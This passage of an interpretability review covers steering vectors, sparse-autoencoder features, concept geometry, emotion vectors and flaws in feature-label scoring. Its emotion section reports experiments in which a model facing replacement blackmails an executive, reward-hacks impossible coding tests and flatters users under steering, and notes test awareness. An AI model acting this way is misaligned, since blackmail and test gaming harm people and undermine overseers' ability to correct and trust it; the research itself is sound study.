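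Subtracting the three or five strongest features of the prompt about not discussing weddings greatly improved a vector built from the other prompt's features. The researchers could not explain why, since the subtracted features seemed to concern the word "constantly". The wedding case shows that negative coefficients can be essential and that a sensible label is a poor guide to a feature's effect. The most useful result, though more modest, came from removing the two features for blank spaces from the original vector, which made it steer better and got rid of stray double spaces in the output.

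More recent comparisons also suggest that a single feature sometimes reproduces the effect of a steering vector and sometimes only part of it. Xie looked for features in Gemma-2-9B-IT that were among the most active when a prompt included a formatting instruction but not when it lacked one. Xie then removed the instruction and steered with either a single feature or the mean difference. For answers in JSON, a structured data format, the mean difference produced the right format 97.6 per cent of the time. The best single feature did so 43.9 per cent of the time, less often than adding the word "JSON" to the prompt (67.1 per cent). For answers in lowercase, the mean difference reached 95.6 per cent and two individual features reached 91.1 and 92.2 per cent, all above the 80 per cent reached with the written instruction. The published descriptions of those two features were about things like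 audio and punctuation, so searching the labels for "lowercase" would probably have missed them.

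## Subspaces and the geometry among concepts

The methods described so far look for one feature or one direction per concept. This suits a property that varies by degree, such as the formality of a text. It works less well for a cycle, a set of categories or a family tree, because a single direction can lose the structure inside the concept. Researchers who study several directions together can also check whether a set of concepts is arranged inside a model the way people would arrange it.

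### When one direction is too little

Suppose that a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the first axis, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value. Rotating the axis separates them but still does not put the week in order, because the projection of a circle onto any direction rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other. The two coordinates together give an angle that identifies the day.

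In a real model the circle would lie in a plane somewhere in a space of thousands of dimensions. To see it, researchers project the activations onto that plane. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are two vectors of length 1 that span the plane at right angles to each other, the projection is

$$Ph = (h \cdot u_1)\,u_1 + (h \cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

A larger subspace adds one term per dimension. Turning $u_1$ and $u_2$ by 45 degrees within the plane leaves $P$ unchanged, so two research groups could find the same plane and report axes with a cosine of only 0.71. Principal angles don't depend on the choice of axes. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to those already used. Two identical planes have two principal angles of 0 degrees. A floor and a wall, which share one line, have angles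 of 0 and 90 degrees.

Individual days can still have good detectors. Projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. This works because the days are the corners of a polygon. A polytope generalises the polygon to any number of dimensions and consists of all weighted averages of a finite set of points. One direction with a threshold can separate any corner of a polytope from the others. Categories with no natural order, such as mammal, bird and fish, may also form a polytope. Three categories at equal distances from one another make a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and ten such categories need nine. A perfect feature for "Monday" or "bird" is therefore compatible with many overall shapes.

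A model might represent counts along a curve instead of a straight line so that a single direction can pick out a middle value. If it stored the numbers 1 to 5 along a line, no direction would give its highest value only at 3, because projections of a line peak at one end. A later component that detects a number with one direction and a threshold could therefore not isolate 3. If the numbers $t$ lie on the curve $(t, t^2)$ instead, the direction $(6, -1)$ gives 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, with the peak at 3. Such a curve is a simple manifold, a set that looks like a straight line or a flat surface up close even if it bends overall.

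### How a dictionary covers a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote template sentences in which mainly one thing changed, such as the day, the temperature or a colour. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, to the activations. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. When they moved the activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This suggests the shapes affect the output, although interventions on subspaces can give false positives. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention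 and partly hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

If the days do lie on a circle, steering with one day's direction can go wrong. Adding Thursday's vector to a Monday activation gives

$$(1.00,\ 0.00) + (-0.90,\ 0.43) = (0.10,\ 0.43)$$

This point lies between Tuesday and Wednesday in angle and is less than half as far from the centre as any real day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of error partly explains the problems with steering through single features.

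An SAE can represent a curve in more than one way. Bhalla and colleagues say that it captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features $S$ can rebuild every point on it to within an error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_{f \in S} z_f\, d_f \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The group may need more features than the subspace has dimensions. The days form a circle in two dimensions, but if the circle is centred on the decoder's constant vector, it takes three features to represent, for example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, because feature strengths cannot be negative. With Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is 1.07 times the first feature plus 0.90 times the second. The first feature is active from Saturday to Wednesday, and its label would probably make little sense without the other two features.

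Alternatively, the SAE can tile the circle with one feature for each day. This takes seven features instead of three, but only one is active at a time, and on Tuesday the total strength is 1 instead of 1.97, so tiling has a lower sparsity penalty. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is guaranteed under certain conditions, one of which limits the cosine between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. For a two-dimensional concept the limit is 1/3, but neighbouring day features have a cosine of 0.62.

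They first tested the theory on artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with a few mixed in each data point. They trained TopK SAEs with different numbers of active features and found that about four captured the manifolds best. With fewer, the SAE split the manifolds among unrelated groups of features. With many more, it spread each manifold over a large set of overlapping features, a state they call dilution.

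For Llama they trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, allowing 64 to 256 active features, and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each manifold they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so these SAEs were in the diluted state. On the years manifold, many features were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade, so a digit feature and a decade feature can together identify a year.

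Finding the members of such a group is difficult without knowing the concept in advance. Features for different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions, so comparing decoder directions can miss the connection. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the pattern of which features are active together. They set $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

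$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $b_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for the other features. Either sign of $J_{ij}$ can indicate that the two features belong to the same group, because features that jointly span a curve tend to be active together, while features that tile it exclude one another.

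Of five measures compared, $J$ and a simpler co-activation probability most clearly separated the features for colours, days and temperature, while decoder cosines failed to separate them. The test was easy because it used only nine features, the best three for each concept. Without supervision, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the pattern.

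### Hierarchies

A hierarchy relates general concepts to specific ones, as "bird" relates to "chicken". The natural test is whether the general (parent) feature is active whenever a specific (child) feature is. Absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its own examples, violates this condition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) sets out requirements for a good hierarchy and applies them to six types of SAE. The parent should be active when the child is, and an active parent should often come with an active child. The parent should usually be at least as strong as the child, and their strengths should rise together. The children should be more specific than the parent and similar to one another.

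They worked with image encoders, so the results bear on language models only indirectly. For most SAE types, they built a graph of features from 500,000 images, linking a child to a parent if the parent was usually active when the child was. They evaluated the graph on another 500,000 images. With the encoder CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, an ordinary TopK SAE yielded a graph of about 2,120 features, with only about 80 at the third level or deeper. Only an SAE trained to reconstruct its input with both few and many active features yielded a much deeper graph, with 1,147 of 3,341 features at those levels. Another design has a two-level hierarchy built in, so its parents and children were reliably active together, but the children were mostly no more specific than the parents.

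The tests also revealed a gradual form of absorption, in which a stronger child goes with a weaker parent even though both are active. The earlier example of the animal direction $a$ and the cat direction $c$ shows how this can happen. Suppose that the cat feature's decoder vector is $c + 0.5a$, ignoring its length. To reconstruct an activation $a + s\,c$, the SAE needs the cat feature at strength $s$ and the animal feature at strength

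$$1 - 0.5\,s$$

The animal feature weakens as the cat becomes clearer, and disappears at $s = 2$. A researcher who used the feature's strength to measure how strongly the model represents an animal would rank the cat pictures in reverse order.

### Comparing whole arrangements

With many concepts, researchers can compare all the relations among them at once using representational similarity analysis. For example, they might ask people to rate how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, treat the two ratings as coordinates, and compute the distance between every pair of emotions. They then compute the distances between the model's internal directions for the same emotions and correlate the two lists. For 171 emotions, each list has 14,535 distances. These are far from independent because each emotion appears in 170 of them, so a fair significance test shuffles the emotion names rather than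 the distances.

Comparing distances does not require the two spaces to share axes, because rotating all the internal directions together leaves every distance unchanged. Comparing individual axes is more fragile. Suppose that emotion directions vary with a standard deviation of 1.0 along a valence axis and 0.9 along a perpendicular arousal axis, from calm to intense. The first principal component is then valence. If the two standard deviations swap at the next layer, the first component becomes arousal, and its correlation with human valence ratings drops from 1 to 0 even though the arrangement has hardly changed.

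Distances between concepts depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Let "sad" be at (0, 0), "grief" at (0, 3) and "happy" at (2, 0), where the first axis is valence and the second is how literary the typical text is. Under the ordinary dot product, "sad" is closer to "happy" (distance 2) than to "grief" (distance 3). But if activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the valence axis and 3 along the literary axis, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation moves "grief" to (0, 1), which is closer to "sad" than "happy" is. This rescaling is equivalent to using the inner product $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

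Neither rule is correct in general, because later layers can amplify a small difference or discard a large one. In their 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and others proposed an inner product based on the vectors the model uses to score output words. They chose it so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. If a match appears under only one inner product, the choice of that inner product needs a justification.

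Cosines also depend on the origin. If "happy" is at (5, 1) and "sad" is at (5, −1), their cosine is 0.92. Subtracting their mean, (5, 0), changes the cosine to −1. The distance between them is 2 in both cases.

### Emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed comparison with human concepts is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, under instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Subtracting this mean makes each vector depend on the list of words, but doesn't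 change the distances between vectors. To reduce unrelated influences, they also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues. They did most of their analysis at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, although only one digit differed and the user sounded cheerful. Similarly, a statement that the user was not feeling an emotion activated that emotion's vector in early layers, but the reading fell to near zero in later ones.

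The emotion vectors formed recognisable groups, such as one for joy and excitement and another for sadness and grief. The first principal component explained 26 per cent of their variance and the second 15 per cent. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human rating study, the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few words, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.68 to 0.89 and 0.46 to 0.80. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the match surprising. They treat it as a sanity check and expect that a simple embedding model might show a similar structure.

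Their main result is that steering with emotions changed the model's preferences. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's reading had predicted the model's preferences before steering.

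Another experiment used a fictional company where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the responsible executive is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, since the final one was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. They measured strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
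|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |

On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65 to 10 per cent as the strength for "calm" increased over the same range. Steering towards "desperate" could make the model cheat without any sign of distress in its text. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately, while steering away from them made it harsher.

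These steering strengths are small compared with the 0.5 that Scherbakov and colleagues used, so general disruption is a less likely explanation. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" also count against it. But an emotion's position on the human valence axis predicted its effect poorly. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, and "angry" increased blackmail only up to a point. At higher strengths, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

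Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects on behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the results as evidence about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. The study also did not find a lasting mood. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. A classifier trained to detect a speaker's underlying emotion did well on data like its training data, but the ordinary documents it rated highest contained little emotion. The researchers add that many other representations contribute to blackmail and reward hacking, and that emotions need not have special status among the model's concepts.

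### A map of a biology textbook

Nobody has distance ratings for every pair of concepts in a whole academic subject, but a textbook arranges those concepts in chapters. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used the textbook *Concepts of Biology*. They began with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features at each of two neighbouring layers. Many of the active features track punctuation or general textbook language, so the researchers compared the features' activity on the biology book with their activity on a history and a geology textbook. They ranked features by how specific they were to biology and how concentrated they were in particular parts of the book, and shortlisted 30,000. An automated judge then checked example sentences for each feature to decide whether its concept was visible in them, belonged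 to biology and was distinctive.

They linked the surviving features that tend to be active in the same sentences. If $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of sentences in which two features are active and $n_{ab}$ is the number in which both are, the weight of the link is

$$J_{ab} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a + n_b - n_{ab}}$$

If one feature is active in 20 sentences and another in 30, with 10 sentences in common, the link between them gets a weight of 0.25. A language model labelled the links from example sentences, and these labels can help correct a misleading feature label. For instance, a feature labelled "yellow" was linked to one for national parks because the shared sentences were about Yellowstone.

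In the sentence-level graph, 87 per cent of link weight joined features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. When Winnicki and colleagues counted features as appearing together if they occurred anywhere in the same chapter, the figure fell to 23 per cent. Features from the same chapter were on average 0.83 times as far apart as features from different chapters, so the chapters form regions that overlap a lot.

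This is weaker evidence about the model's knowledge than it appears. The filter already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, as the researchers acknowledge. Any two features active in the same sentence are also active in the same chapter. A graph that linked the book's own words in the same way would also put "trachea" near "lung". Comparing the feature graphs with such a word graph would show how much the features add, but Winnicki and colleagues only compare their sentence, paragraph and chapter graphs with one another.

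They built a second graph that links features at one layer to features at the next through a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts how the activation changes between the layers. A link is strong if the source feature points in a direction the transcoder reads, the transcoder writes in a direction that raises the target feature, and all the parts are active on the same token. The researchers present these links as plausible pathways, not as the model's actual causal structure.

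Comparing such a graph with a biologist's own classification would be ontology matching, the task of pairing the entries of two systems of concepts by their names and relations. Relations alone may not be enough. The circle formed by the seven days of the week looks the same after any of seven rotations, with or without a reflection, so its points can be named in 14 ways that preserve every distance. Identifying which point is Monday requires evidence from outside the geometry, such as texts about Monday. Feature labels may be wrong, so it makes sense to test a few pairs on texts before using them to match the rest.

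### What word statistics can produce

Language models learn from text, so a shared geometry could come from patterns in how people use words. Suppose two days of the week appear near each other at a rate that depends only on how far apart they are: 3 for neighbours, 2 for days two apart and 1 for days three apart, with 4 for a day paired with itself. A simple method gives each day a vector so that the dot products equal these numbers. After subtracting the mean of the seven vectors, 84 per cent of the remaining variation lies in one plane, where the days form a perfect circle. The circle appears because the table of rates stays the same if every day moves forward by one. The method is not given a calendar and cannot compute which day comes three days after Friday.

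Bhalla and colleagues base their search for manifolds partly on a 2026 result by Karkada and others that symmetries in the data's statistics produce these curved shapes. The hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP show the influence of words. For example, one general feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look quite different but share the word "pool".

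A model could learn a geometry from word statistics and still rely on it, and the steering results suggest that Claude does rely on its emotion vectors. But if word counts alone would produce the same geometry, finding it in a model is weak evidence that the directions represent the concepts they are named after.

One control is to measure how much of the match remains after accounting for word statistics. Let $r_{HM}$ be the correlation between human and model distances, and $r_{HW}$ and $r_{MW}$ their correlations with distances from a simple word embedding. The partial correlation is

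$$\frac{r_{HM} - r_{HW}\, r_{MW}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HW}^2)(1 - r_{MW}^2)}}$$

If the three values were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.50, so the model would match people more closely than the word embedding explains. Sofroniew and colleagues predict that an embedding model might show similar structure but do not report this comparison. They barred the stories from naming the emotion, but this helps only partly because stories of grief still mention tears more often. Scherbakov and colleagues showed with a word-count classifier that indirect vocabulary can be enough to tell story sets apart.

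To see how much depends on the stories, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the emotion analysis on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both models on both sets. These are the highest correlations at any layer:

| Model | Stories by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
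| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence match appears with either set of stories, but the arousal match depends mostly on which model wrote them. The best of 30 or 40 layers could reach nearly 0.2 by chance, so the Apertus stories provide hardly any evidence of an arousal axis. Word statistics could still explain the valence match, because both sets are about the same emotions and both models learned from human text.

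These correlations use only the first two principal components, so some of the low values may be due to rotation. In Gemma, the valence correlation collapsed around layer 18 while the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. Valence may have moved to another component, as in the earlier example. In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found arousal in the second or third component, depending on the layer. Predicting the ratings of held-out words from several components at once would show whether the information was lost.

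Stronger controls break the usual link between words and meaning. The Tylenol prompt does this for a single measurement by changing the danger while keeping almost every word. Doing the same for a geometry would require building all the emotion vectors from texts matched in this way. A prompt can also give familiar words new relations. Bhalla and colleagues cite work by Park and others (2025) in which the statistics of a prompt led the model to arrange its representations according to an arbitrary graph. Associations from training cannot explain that arrangement, but the statistics of the prompt still can.

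Sofroniew and colleagues also show that two sets of vectors can have nearly the same geometry but different meanings. Using dialogues between two people, they built one set of 171 vectors for the speaker's emotions and another for the listener's. The similarities among emotions followed nearly the same pattern in both sets, yet the two vectors for each emotion were almost at right angles. A researcher could distinguish the speaker's anger from the listener's with a handful of dialogues in which only one of them is angry, but not by comparing distances between vectors with human ratings.

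## Testing whether a feature's label predicts when it is active

Searching a dictionary by name and matching a map of features to human concepts both rely on feature labels. Labeling a feature links it to a concept, since the label implies that the concept can be read from that one feature. Researchers can test a label by checking whether the feature is active on texts that fit the label and inactive on texts that don't. Dictionaries are so large that language models write nearly all the labels and do most of the testing.

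### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for labelling whole dictionaries of features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B to write a short description from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. One feature's excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The resulting description was prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often expressing a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

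Excerpts of 32 tokens suit features that respond to a word or phrase, but they probably miss what a feature tracks over a whole document. The choice of text also affects how many features are active at all. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of those in a typical layer were never active on the 10 million tokens. On another collection, closer to the SAE's training text, only 1 per cent were never active.

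### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest test is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for single neurons. A language model reads the label and a text and predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $p_t$ and the real ones $z_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)^2 \;\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

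Suppose that the label is "words for going back" and the text has five tokens:

| | want | to | quickly | circle | back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Predicted strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both rows have a mean of 2, and the formula gives $30/\sqrt{48 \times 30} \approx 0.79$. The score is lower because the prediction gives "circle" and "back" the same value. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, since correlation does not depend on scale. In practice, the sum runs over the tokens of several texts together.

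Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. SAE features are inactive almost everywhere, so knowing when a feature is active explains most of the variation in its strength. Two of their tests therefore use only yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads the label and an unmarked text, then says whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. If the feature is active on "retreat", the right answer for "The troops were forced to retreat" is yes. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer says whether they fit the label. It should say yes if "retreat" is marked, and no for a text about frozen pizzas with "pizzas" marked.

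Balanced accuracy is a suitable score for both:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\big)$$

A scorer that correctly classifies 9 of 10 active texts and 8 of 10 inactive ones has an accuracy of 0.85, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing.

Comparing fuzzing and detection can reveal what is wrong with a label. Suppose a feature is active on "back" only when the word means a return, but its label is just "the word 'back'". In fuzzing, the active texts have "back" marked and the inactive ones have random words marked, so this label scores well. In detection, it wrongly predicts activity on "my back hurts".

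### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be concise and accurate about those examples, but often miss the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling examples evenly from ten bands of activation strength covers more of that activity, but can produce labels too broad to mean much.

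Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts in a collection. The 50 texts that activate it most strongly are about volcanic eruptions, and the rest describe other sudden outbursts, such as a burst of anger. A label writer who sees only the top 50 will suggest "volcanic eruptions". This label looks perfect when tested on those same 50 texts, but it fits only 5 per cent of the 1,000. A writer who sees a mixture might suggest "dramatic events", which fits all 1,000 but also fits thousands of texts on which the feature is inactive.

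A feature's label can fit text that doesn't activate the feature and miss text that does. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemma feature that Neuronpedia labelled as coding syntax related to web development. A text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but one about the programming language Dart activated it at 135.54. GPT-5 labelled a Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but the feature seems to respond to "Hates" in film titles. A text with several such titles activated it at 12.44, about four times the highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded for it. The "top examples" on such a site are only the strongest from the text its operators ran, so other text may activate the feature much more strongly.

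A label writer who sees only texts where the feature is active also cannot tell which of their shared properties matter. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B for features that are mostly active in one of 15 languages. The labels of two English-specific features don't mention English. One describes conversational fragments and filler words, and the other describes numbers, dates and punctuation in formal writing. The label writer probably saw only English excerpts, so the language did not stand out. Adding some texts in other languages where the feature was inactive might have fixed this.

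### Precision, recall and rare concepts

A label's recall is the share of active texts that it predicts to be active. Its precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Andrylie and colleagues report an average recall of 0.64 and average precision of 0.85 for their language features.

Precision depends heavily on how common the active texts are. The random baseline in these tests was 50 per cent, which suggests that about half the test texts were active. In that case, the two averages imply a false alarm rate of about

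$$0.64 \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.11$$

If a feature is active on only 1 text in 1,000, using a label with the same rates on 100,000 texts would correctly flag 64 of the 100 active ones and produce about 11,300 false alarms. Precision would be 0.6 per cent, even though balanced accuracy is 0.76 in both settings. Anyone who wants to use a label to find rare texts, such as reward hacks among ordinary coding sessions, needs to know the false alarm rate on realistic data.

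Using random inactive texts can also hide a label's errors completely. Suppose that 100 texts in a million mention watermelon, and that a feature is active on 50 of them and on nothing else. The label "watermelon" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.5, because the feature is inactive on half of the watermelon texts. A test with the 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones would include an inactive watermelon text only about once in 400 tests, so the measured precision would nearly always be 1.

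Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for this failure directly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, without its label, and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They measured this for a sample of features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 sampled features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

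Testing each feature on ten texts gives only a rough estimate. A feature that is really active on 80 per cent of such texts would score half or less about 3 per cent of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain the low scores either. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts.

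The true share of insensitive features could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled. Some were active too rarely, and others were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared. Absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of a general one, would produce this pattern. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more precise features that are each inactive on more of the text their labels describe.

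### Scoring a label without reading it

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scorer needs the label to achieve it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, preprint, October 2026) showed that simple rules that use neither the label nor the text can do very well on some widely used test sets. Chen's main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B scored every run except one, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored.

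A typical run has 20 active texts and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cut each active text to 17 tokens around the token where the feature was strongest, and in 91.3 per cent of these texts that token is the ninth, at the centre. Its software marks the tokens where the feature is strong in active texts, but marks randomly chosen tokens in inactive ones. The random generator restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks in inactive texts always fall in the same places, almost never at the centre. A rule that classifies a text as active whenever its ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which read the label and the text, averaged 0.838.

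The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring software and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive texts were instead placed at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is consistent with chance. Another shortcut, which only counts marks, doesn't depend on the inferred positions. It scored 0.969, because the software gives inactive texts 3.6 marks on average and active texts 1.9.

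Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that reads only the marks:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the patterns of marks in active and inactive texts. It is 0 if each pattern is equally common in both groups and 1 if no pattern appears in both. At 0, every such rule scores exactly 0.5. Copying the marks of a random active text onto each inactive one could achieve this, though Chen did not build such a test.

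Other pipelines have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma use longer texts without centring, and the centre rule drops to 0.552. But counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, in a small sample of 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of delphi, the software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, always marks the same position in inactive texts, so answering yes whenever that position is unmarked scores 0.978. It also takes 10 of its 50 test examples from those it showed the label writer. In OpenAI's simulation data, the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

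These results show which shortcuts the data allow, but GPT-4 could not have used the order of the texts because it never saw that order. Chen also looked for signs that the fuzzing scorers had used the centre shortcut and found little. For each of three language models, the runs on 50 features included 11 active texts with no mark at the centre. The models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of these, and they correctly rejected all five inactive texts with a marked centre. With so few texts, the models could still have relied on the shortcut some of the time. They were also somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, so it is unclear whether they used the count.

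To test whether a scorer can succeed without the position shortcut, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random offsets, so the token with the strongest activation could be anywhere in the window. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of writing text. Across 49 features, its simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. Guessing the same position for every feature scored at most 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Labels therefore carry information about when features are active, and models can use it.

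Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's centred texts, at 0.478, but those texts are shorter and the feature is active in a larger share of them. Jev ranked the features fairly similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A test that Chen specified in advance did not show that the shortcut distorts rankings, but the test may not be very sensitive. On artificial rankings, it detected a distortion only when the layout of the texts contributed at least 60 per cent of the mixture.

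The risk is clearer for models trained on such data. Chen trained a small network on the stored texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, it scored 0.526 when trained with labels and 0.438 when trained without them. On the natural windows, the version with labels fell to 0.193.

Chen is affiliated with Dimension Gate and used Jev's public interface. The paper declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, and gives no sign of a commercial interest. TypeSafe AI does not disclose Jev's design or training data, and two open models of the same type did no better with real labels than with shuffled ones. The Llama result is therefore important because other researchers can repeat it. Chen plans to release the code on publication, so for now the reconstructed marks depend on one unreviewed preprint.

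Any study can easily add a control that shuffles the labels. Reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label would also show how high a score is possible without it. These controls would not solve every problem, however, as Chen cites work in which label scores were also high for SAEs trained on models with random weights.

### Labels that learn from the feature

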